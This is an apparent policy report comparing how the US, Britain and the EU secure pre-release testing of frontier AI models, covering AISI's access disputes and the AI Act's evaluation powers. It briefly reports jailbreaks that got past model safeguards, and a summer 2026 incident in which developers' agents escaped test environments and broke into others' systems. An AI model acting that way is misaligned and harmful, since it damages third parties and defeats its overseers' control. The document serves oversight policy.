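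Some company statements in 2026 fit the assurance game. OpenAI reportedly supported the 90-day draft, and Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry wanted the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured. But such statements require companies to give up little, and a company near the front has an obvious interest in a rule that slows everyone equally. An early launch is probably worth more to a company trying to catch up, which may see a prisoner's dilemma even while the leaders see an assurance game. Meta's opposition would fit that reading. If so, a voluntary agreement would attract the companies that need it least.

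Suppose a rule requires American developers A and B to run long tests but does not cover C, a rival in another country. A and B must then wait while C can release sooner, so both have a reason to lobby against the rule. How much this matters depends on how far behind C is. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, the most likely source of such competition, were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day delay between two-fifths and three-quarters.

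The argument about China is fairly weak against a 30-day test and much stronger against a 90-day one. Even a 90-day delay gives up only part of the lead in products on sale, since research continues during the wait. The rule fails when a foreign rival is close enough to overtake during the test and customers are willing to switch to it. A government with a large market can prevent some of this by applying the rule to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based, but C could still rush its models to customers elsewhere.

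### Companies that bargain alone

Competition also affects which governments get to test. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access can give a developer an edge in procurement, and that being named a trusted partner may be worth more commercially than not being one. Few other governments can offer contracts on that scale. Developers are also reluctant, according to RUSI, to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator, which AISI is not.

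RUSI's larger worry is that competition makes developers easy for the government to influence. Without a shared standard for access, each company negotiates its own terms with Washington and faces pressure alone. A company that refuses risks losing business to competitors that agreed. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI, Google and others kept largely quiet and sought their own deals. RUSI doubts that a company in Anthropic's position has much leverage to refuse a request for "voluntary" access. It thinks a common standard would make such pressure easier to resist but wouldn't end it.

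The events of June fit this account well. The administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 and would approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. No published rule required OpenAI or its competitors to accept such restrictions.

Washington also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the decision in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In the most obvious case of rivals treating a government differently, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, and OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This may reflect the change in Washington's position more than a difference between the two companies. Even after the reversal, *The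 Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unclear whether the unpublished American framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

The request about AISI also casts doubt on RUSI's remedy, because it seems to have gone to several developers, and bargaining together might not have protected them. A single standard could even make developers easier to steer, because a government that controlled it could change every company's behaviour at once. RUSI recognises part of this danger and warns that the White House and the developers might write the standard between themselves. Publishing the criteria for access would help more than unity alone, because a foreign government could then at least tell whether a refusal came from the developer, the host state or the standard.

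Competition can also widen access, because a developer that wants a government's goodwill has reason to offer more than its rivals do. Anthropic's promises to American officials after the export dispute are one example. On the day Trump signed the order, the company also announced wider access to Mythos, which RUSI reads partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. A government with several developers seeking its favour can use one developer's offer to press the others for more, and a refusal from one matters less if another grants access.

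Developers extend goodwill mainly to governments that can help or harm them. The United States can offer defence contracts and threaten export controls. Most other governments have smaller budgets and no comparable threat, so they have to offer something else, such as a large market or testers who can find problems the developer missed.

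## Britain: testing by invitation

Britain has mostly offered testers to developers, and no British law obliges a developer to show the government an unreleased model. Even so, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading AI companies. The figure doesn't separate unreleased models from ones already on sale, but the companies' documents confirm that several were unreleased. In autumn 2026, it became clear that this access depended on the White House as well as the companies.

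### How AISI got access without a law

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of AI progress surprised even them. That June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. In November, he launched the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park, where developers and governments agreed to cooperate on testing models before release.

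These promises carried no penalties, and some companies soon failed to keep them. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the House of Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release tests. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused, and public embarrassment was about the most severe sanction Britain had.

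The AI Security Institute (AISI) improved its position mainly by hiring people whom developers wanted to hear from. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has attracted top technical staff although it pays less than private companies. Its budget of £66 million a year is large for a government testing body but very small next to a frontier developer's. AISI also has priority use of Britain's public AI supercomputers, but it can't use them to run a closed model whose weights stay with the developer.

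In return, developers get expert criticism for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI's specialists also look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get round a model's safeguards on almost any harmful request. Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, although AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The trend is good evidence that safeguards improved, but it doesn't show how much AISI contributed, because developers were also attacking and repairing the safeguards themselves.

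Developers also get a discreet tester that can't punish them. In January 2026, a written question in Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models AISI can test, for commercial and security reasons, according to Hansard. This discretion probably makes companies more willing to grant access, but it also makes it harder for Parliament to notice when they refuse.

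### What Britain got from the Mythos tests

AISI's sabotage and cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview show the value of the arrangement to a state that didn't host the developer. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, two ministers wrote to British business leaders about the cyber threat from AI. They warned that new models were becoming able to do work, such as finding weaknesses, that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

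A minister told the House of Lords in June that the government had also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators. According to Hansard, she said that many basic precautions would make the new models less effective in attacks. That advice is useful, and a government that knew about the model only from press reports would have had less reason to be confident in it.

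Britain could have issued a warning without AISI, since Anthropic published a long account of its own tests. AISI added a check by people with no stake in selling the model. It also had results for earlier models on the same simulated network, so officials could see how much had changed. Ministers still rely on this kind of evidence. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend.

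### Autumn 2026, by date

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, to approved partners. The company announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners, including international ones.

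The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model. According to ITPro, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release a week earlier. The problem still seemed to involve one company, but British officials were already worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology firms. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged that AI poses risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

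**22 September.** Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

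On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times.

### What is confirmed and what is inferred

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was going only to American organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to it. Both facts are well established. The request is nearly as certain, because an official from each government spoke to reporters about it anonymously. The evidence for the reversal is the Telegraph's report and what happened afterwards.

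It is only an inference that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed so far, but the model came out 23 days before Politico's story, and the accounts by Stan and ITPro don't say when the White House first asked. Another plausible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 went out on the same terms as Mythos 5, which had returned only to American organisations after the June export controls. Either way, the US government was probably involved in the decision, since Anthropic said it was coordinating with Washington on who could have the model.

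The official's remark about "every new frontier model" also needs some care, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have finished with Astra before AISI began, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

It is even less certain whether AISI saw any of the three models of 22 September before launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) links them to the request, and its subheading refers to a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. But the article relies on Politico's report, and neither company answered ITPro's questions.

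Asking companies to wait is milder than telling them to refuse, but a long enough wait can have the same effect. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after first using it internally, so a full 30-day American review would have left AISI 12 days to test it. If a developer finished a model only 25 days before launch, the same review would leave AISI no time to test it before release.

The official's reason for the request doesn't justify this very well. It makes sense to secure American systems before giving a powerful hacking model to foreign companies, which might misuse it or lose control of it. Remote testing by an allied institute is much less risky, although AISI's incident in July means the risk isn't zero. American and British testers could also work at the same time.

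Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was back after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so it may not match how long AISI was without access. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, which is the best evidence that the reversal was real. However, SecureBio had received a version of the model 15 days before AISI's network test began, so AISI was not first in line. The table sets out the public record for the main models.

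| Model | Release | Did AISI have access before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | Yes | A written question in Parliament, which the minister did not dispute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Yes | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes | Anthropic and a British minister |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late summer 2026 | Yes | The Cabinet Office, in ITPro |
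| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to US organisations | No | AISI's director, in Stan |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Press reports of the American request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Yes | AISI |

The evidence for renewed access is therefore good for OpenAI and thinner for Anthropic, the company whose model started the dispute.

### Whether Britain has used Google DeepMind's headquarters

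Google DeepMind should be the easiest developer for Britain to test, because its executives and many of its researchers work in London and Parliament can make laws that bind them. Britain has not used that power to require tests, and DeepMind has cooperated voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

Parliament can question executives more easily when they are nearby, but even this advantage is smaller than it looks. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing on AI safety on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including on how they work with AISI. Three of the four companies have their headquarters in California.

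DeepMind's London headquarters may have given Britain some protection in September. Politico's report on the request named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, and the reason the White House official gave was that they were American companies. However, DeepMind's parent company is also American, and DeepMind had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Timing could also explain the omission, since Google's run of four Gemini 4 releases began only around the end of September. The effect of the headquarters would be clearer if Washington asked Google to keep a model from AISI, but there is no public report that it has.

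Britain has reasons not to use its legal power. A testing law that applied only to developers based in Britain would penalise DeepMind, the only frontier developer with its headquarters there, and could push Google to move sensitive projects to California. The prospect of such a law, which gives DeepMind a reason to keep cooperating, is therefore more useful to Britain than the law itself would be.

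Britain could more usefully ask developers to let independent experts work inside their offices, though distance makes this difficult. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that such experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He didn't name a company, but DeepMind would be an obvious place to start, because AISI's staff could work in its London offices for months without moving abroad. They could watch how employees use an unreleased model and ask questions as odd results came up, which would be much closer to internal testing in the strict sense. They still wouldn't see some of the work, because Google's computers and many of its staff are elsewhere.

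### The case for a legal power

The governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, as oliritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Two years later, there was still no such law, and members of both Houses had begun to press for one.

In the Lords debate of 16 June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer added that Anthropic had released the models anyway, and that AISI should have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not address the specific claim. She repeated the government's view that existing regulators should handle AI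 in their own sectors.

The exchange doesn't show that the release was reckless. AISI breaks the safeguards of every model it tests, so a rule against launching any model with a known weakness would stop nearly all launches. Whether this release was reckless depends on how serious the weakness was, how hard it was to exploit, and whether Anthropic fixed it in time. But at present the company decides these questions itself, even when AISI disagrees.

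After the incidents of July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also asked how confident ministers were in developers' own pre-release tests. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called on the government to act immediately. That report adds to the political pressure for an AI law, but it covers different harms, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, and has little bearing on whether AISI should have a right to test models.

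The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most direct case on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework and recommends ways to close each one. The second gap is the lack of statutory powers to access models. Others include the lack of independent checks on safety claims, weak controls on what developers do with models before release, and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

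The committee praises what AISI has achieved through cooperation but argues that cooperation guarantees very little. A developer can withhold a new model, fail to disclose an incident, or carry on as planned when its own safety assessment is more favourable than the government's. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable.

The first part of this argument is hard to dispute after September. AISI had the staff, the methods and a good working relationship with Anthropic, and it still didn't get Mythos 5.1. But this doesn't show that a law would have got AISI the model.

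If Parliament had passed the simplest kind of access law, no company could have offered a frontier model in Britain until AISI had had time to test it. This law would have covered the models of 22 September if their developers wanted British customers, but not Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to organisations in the United States. To cover Mythos 5.1, the law would have had to apply to any company doing business in Britain, wherever it released the model, and British officials could have enforced this only against the company's other British business.

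The law would also have caused a conflict with Washington, which had shown in June how much pressure it could put on a developer. A company that had to choose between a British duty to share and an American request to wait would probably do as the Americans asked and launch late in Britain. The law would then have delayed the launch for British customers and perhaps secured a test before it, but not before the American launch. The committee acknowledges part of the problem, noting that companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

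An effective law could require a developer to provide a connection, a version of the model without safeguards and a certain number of tokens, but it would be much harder to make an engineer volunteer that the model performs better with a different tool. A company's lawyers might discourage that sort of help if the results could later count against the company.

### Reynolds's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's reply in a BBC interview on 6 December. He rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His main reason, quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026), was that it would be "counterproductive" if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He added that companies develop the most advanced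 models first in the United States and later in China, so no one country could deal with the problem by passing a law. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) presents the same interview as an argument that domestic legislation can't slow advanced AI.

The objection that no single country can solve the problem is strong against a law to restrain AI development, but rather weak against a law giving AISI access to models for testing. Reynolds is almost certainly right that Britain can't slow American or Chinese development by itself. But an access law would only need to let the British government find out what a model could do before British companies and criminals got hold of it.

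The warning about losing access is more serious, and it concerns security as well as growth. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. If a developer withheld its best model from Britain, British banks and hospitals would have to defend themselves with older models, while attackers abroad might have the new one. Even a month's delay would matter, because it would mean using models with time horizons about 17% shorter than the newest, at METR's November rate.

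How likely a developer is to stay away depends on what the law demands. A law requiring OpenAI to keep allowing four-day tests like the one in November would be a small burden, and it would be odd for the company to give up its British customers to avoid one. A power to halt a launch, which the committee treats as a separate gap, is a much bigger threat, because one decision in London could cost a company weeks of sales and embarrass it everywhere else. Companies might well withhold models from Britain to avoid that. Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger against the committee's whole programme than against a narrow right to test.

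In the remarks Faisal quotes, Reynolds doesn't name any developer that has threatened to leave. Avoiding legislation also didn't protect Britain in September, when it lost access to a model without having passed any law. A defender of Reynolds could answer that Britain regained access within weeks because it had stayed on good terms with the companies and the White House, and that a legal fight would have lasted longer. That may be true, but the public reports don't explain why Washington changed its mind.

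The European Union is the closest real test of the warning, because its AI Office already has legal powers over the same developers. But Britain's market is smaller, so a company would lose less by leaving it.

### Where AISI would fit in a law

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* supports a narrow bill on frontier AI safety but argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A separate regulator could instead order a company to provide a model, and AISI would test it and report the results.

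This is sensible up to a point. Developers are more open with AISI than with the EU's AI Office partly because AISI can't fine them. But if a regulator could stop a launch because of AISI's results, developers would have reason to be guarded with both bodies, even if they were legally separate. As a compromise, the regulator could act only on formal tests, with agreed methods and a right of reply, while AISI kept its informal exchanges with engineers confidential. Parliament could also start with a right of access and delay the power to stop launches until AISI had more experience of disagreeing with developers.

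AISI has warned about the risks of AI, but in the public passages of its letter to the prime minister it does not take a side on whether testing should be compulsory. Its directors wrote the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on 29 November, and Burnham read out two passages at the hearing the next day. In one, they warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and in the other, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

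None of these passages mentions access to models, but they affect which kinds of access are worth having. If the main danger arises while a company is using an unreleased model to build its successor, a test in the last week before launch comes too late to catch it. A law that guaranteed AISI only the kind of access it had in November would not address that danger. The committee's proposals on internal use and Burnham's suggestion of placing experts inside companies go further. Both would require more from developers than they have so far offered AISI, and a law requiring it would make Reynolds's warning more credible.

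Britain may find it easier to ask for this alongside other countries. It holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants an agreement on AI that year. If several large markets required the same tests, a developer could not avoid them by withholding its models from Britain, and Reynolds's point that no country can act alone would then be an argument for a common rule. But the United States is also a G20 member, so any agreement there would need its consent, and in September its government was asking American companies to make AISI wait.

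## The European Union: legal powers without a leading developer

The European Union hosts no leading developer, but it already has a legal right to test models, which the British committee wants for Britain. Its power comes from its market. The AI Act binds companies inside and outside the EU that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before doing so, which gives officials someone in the EU to answer their requests.

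The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that today's frontier models almost certainly exceed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission should receive this notice before the model is finished. AISI has no right to such notice and depends on developers to tell it that a model is coming.

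### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the consolidated AI Act, it can request the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

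Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can act only if the documents it obtained were insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. Before requesting access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, which may show officials what the company already knows.

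The Act itself mentions access through APIs (connections that let one program send requests to another) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets officials ask for much more, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. They can require the developer to switch off logs that would record their work, whereas AISI had to ask developers to promise not to log its prompts.

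Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable legal right. But access to systems doesn't guarantee that engineers will answer frankly, and access to weights doesn't necessarily include a copy of them. If the Commission asked an American developer for a copy, the US government could impose an export control to stop the transfer, and the company would face contradictory orders.

The Commission may also have to choose between independent experts who have recent testing experience and those who have no ties to developers. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but private groups mostly learn to test unreleased models by working with developers.

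If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce that risk. Under Article 93, it can also request that the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

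Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion in that year could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which would be only 1.5% of its current turnover if its sales had since doubled. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

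### What developers submit under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice describes how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed. PPC Land reported that Meta refused.

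Signatories produce two main documents: a general framework for managing severe risks and a detailed Model Report for each model they put on the market. Pistillo (2025) quotes some of the Model Report's requirements in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research. The developer must describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and outline the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

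Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The developer makes that judgement itself. At release, the AI Office gets a detailed file about the model, but it has to use its separate powers to run the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that although a material change in a model's capabilities requires a new assessment, the developer largely decides which changes are material.

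The Code also covers tests by private outside evaluators, who should get "appropriate access". RUSI notes that the Code doesn't define this phrase. A developer could therefore give evaluators the Code's 20 business days with the finished product, leave every filter on and argue that it had complied. Under those conditions, SecureBio would have missed the weakness it found in GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared only when OpenAI turned the external filters off.

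The phrase also does not specify how many tokens evaluators can use, whether they can read the model's chain of thought, or whether the developer's engineers must help them. The Commission could settle much of this by extending the list in its July regulation, which now covers only evaluations for the Commission, to private evaluators.

### When the powers begin

On the simplest reading of the AI Act, the AI Office can't demand access to a model until European customers can use it. Article 2(8), as reproduced by ETO Agora, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. According to Freshfields, a law firm, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges.

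The Commission said that the AI Office would clarify which duties apply during development, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines that followed.

Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply earlier, when a developer's own staff start using a model for their work. Pistillo sets out the full argument, which has five premises.

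1. The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, wherever the company is based.
2. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". The users can therefore be its own employees.
3. Frontier developers use their models in-house as parts of larger systems, with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market.
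4. Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a system enters service, so the exemption ends when internal use begins.
5. Another exemption, Article 2(6), covers only systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A model that also writes code for commercial products has a second purpose.

If all five hold, the AI Office's powers begin well before the public release. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, describes the question as open. It also gives other arguments for the same conclusion. One is that the Act applies when people in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad.

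The fifth premise is fairly strong, because few frontier developers could say that science was a model's only purpose. The third is the weakest. Article 92 gives the AI Office power to evaluate models. Article 2 mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, and Apollo relies on Recital 97 to close this gap. But a recital can't create a legal duty by itself, and Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Much in-house research would fit that exemption.

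The fourth premise is also open to dispute, because internal use can itself be a form of testing. Under Recital 25, the exemption covers product-oriented research and testing, as well as pure science, until the product enters service or reaches the market. Anthropic discovered Claude Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours during six weeks in which its staff gave the model real work. It would be reasonable for Anthropic to call those weeks a test or for Apollo to call them deployment.

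The Commission's reading lies between the two. In its *General FAQ*, it counts a model as placed on the market if the model is used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that maintains a chatbot sold in Europe might qualify, while one that only runs research experiments probably wouldn't. The guidelines behind this answer aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

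The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail for a model used only in American research offices, but Apollo's reading is more persuasive when employees in the EU use the model for commercial work.

### A model with three months of internal use

Suppose an American developer passes the training threshold on 1 January. On 1 March, it gives the finished model to staff in San Francisco and Dublin for everyday work, and on 1 June it releases it worldwide. The two readings give different results.

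| Date | Narrow reading | Apollo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 January | The developer notifies the Commission | The developer notifies the Commission |
| 1 March, internal use begins | The AI Office can ask for access but can't insist | The use in Dublin brings the model under the Act, and the AI Office can demand access |
| 1 June, public release | The AI Office's powers begin | The powers have already applied for 92 days |

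On the narrow reading, the AI Office could know about the model for four and a half months without being able to demand a test. On Apollo's reading, it would have 92 days, about three times the 30 days that fit AISI's timetable reasonably well. But it would still need legal grounds and would have to consult the Board, so it couldn't start testing immediately.

The developer could also easily weaken Apollo's case by keeping the model from its Dublin staff until June. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's output reaching the EU, perhaps because code the model wrote in California ran in a product sold in the EU. That argument is harder to make because the rule about output refers to AI systems, while the AI Office's testing powers concern models.

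Even on the narrow reading, the developer would eventually have to account for those three months. Pistillo notes that once a model is covered, the duty to assess and reduce risks extends over its whole life, including development before release. The AI Office could therefore ask in June for test results and incident records from March. This gives the developer a reason to test carefully and keep good records, but it wouldn't help officials prevent an accident in April.

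### What European bodies have obtained

European access to the Mythos models has come late and by negotiation. Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by June 2026, according to Agence Europe. The American export order of 12 June then cut the agency off, although some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

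On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came 93 days after Anthropic released the model to selected partners and nine days after it released the successor, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, but it is unclear whether the agency had any of them before their public release.

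The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access to Mythos 5. The Commission's new powers may have helped. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, had said in June that access would become mandatory where necessary from August. But Anthropic was also negotiating with Washington over which foreign partners could have the model, which could explain the timing equally well. There is no public sign that the Commission used Article 92, or that the AI Office tested any of these models before release.

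The AI Office also has fewer people for this work than its British counterpart. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission has added a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can warn the AI Office about a model or evaluate one on its behalf, but most members have academic jobs, so they are unlikely to spend five months building a test network, as AISI did. As far as is known, the EU lacks the capacity to make full use of its legal powers.

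### The planned investigations

The first serious use of these powers concerns the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said on 14 October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

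On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

An investigation would test the limits of Article 2(8), because both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 2(8) gives OpenAI a good defence for models it had not yet released. Apollo's argument would help the Commission only if OpenAI's staff were already using the same models for ordinary work. Anthropic's defence would be weaker if any of the Claude models involved was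 already on sale in Europe, since Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model goes on sale.

Timing could also help the companies. Both incidents took place before 2 August, during the first year of the rules, when the Commission had promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The July regulation lets the Commission impose fines up to five years after the conduct but doesn't settle how strictly it can judge events from that first year. The investigations may therefore matter more for what they establish about unreleased models than for any fine.

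### Whether fines make developers less open

RUSI observes, in a single sentence without examples, that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The record so far is consistent with this. ENISA, which can't fine developers under the AI Act, received Mythos 5, and AISI, which isn't a regulator either, has tested many unreleased models. But Anthropic released Mythos 5 mainly for defensive cybersecurity, so ENISA, as a cybersecurity agency, was a natural recipient whatever the AI Office's powers.

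Fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation, because developers give CAISI access to their models even though it belongs to the Commerce Department, which barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic responded by promising the American government more access. But that government can also offer contracts and protection, and a company based in California can't easily leave its jurisdiction. The AI Office has much less to offer in return for early access to a model.

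Legal risk probably affects how well companies cooperate more than whether they cooperate. The European Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, so the company's lawyers will want to check every reply first. The Commission tries to avoid this by starting with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeping its formal powers in reserve. But the same office handles both the dialogues and the formal requests, so an engineer who speaks freely in a dialogue may still worry about where the notes will end up.

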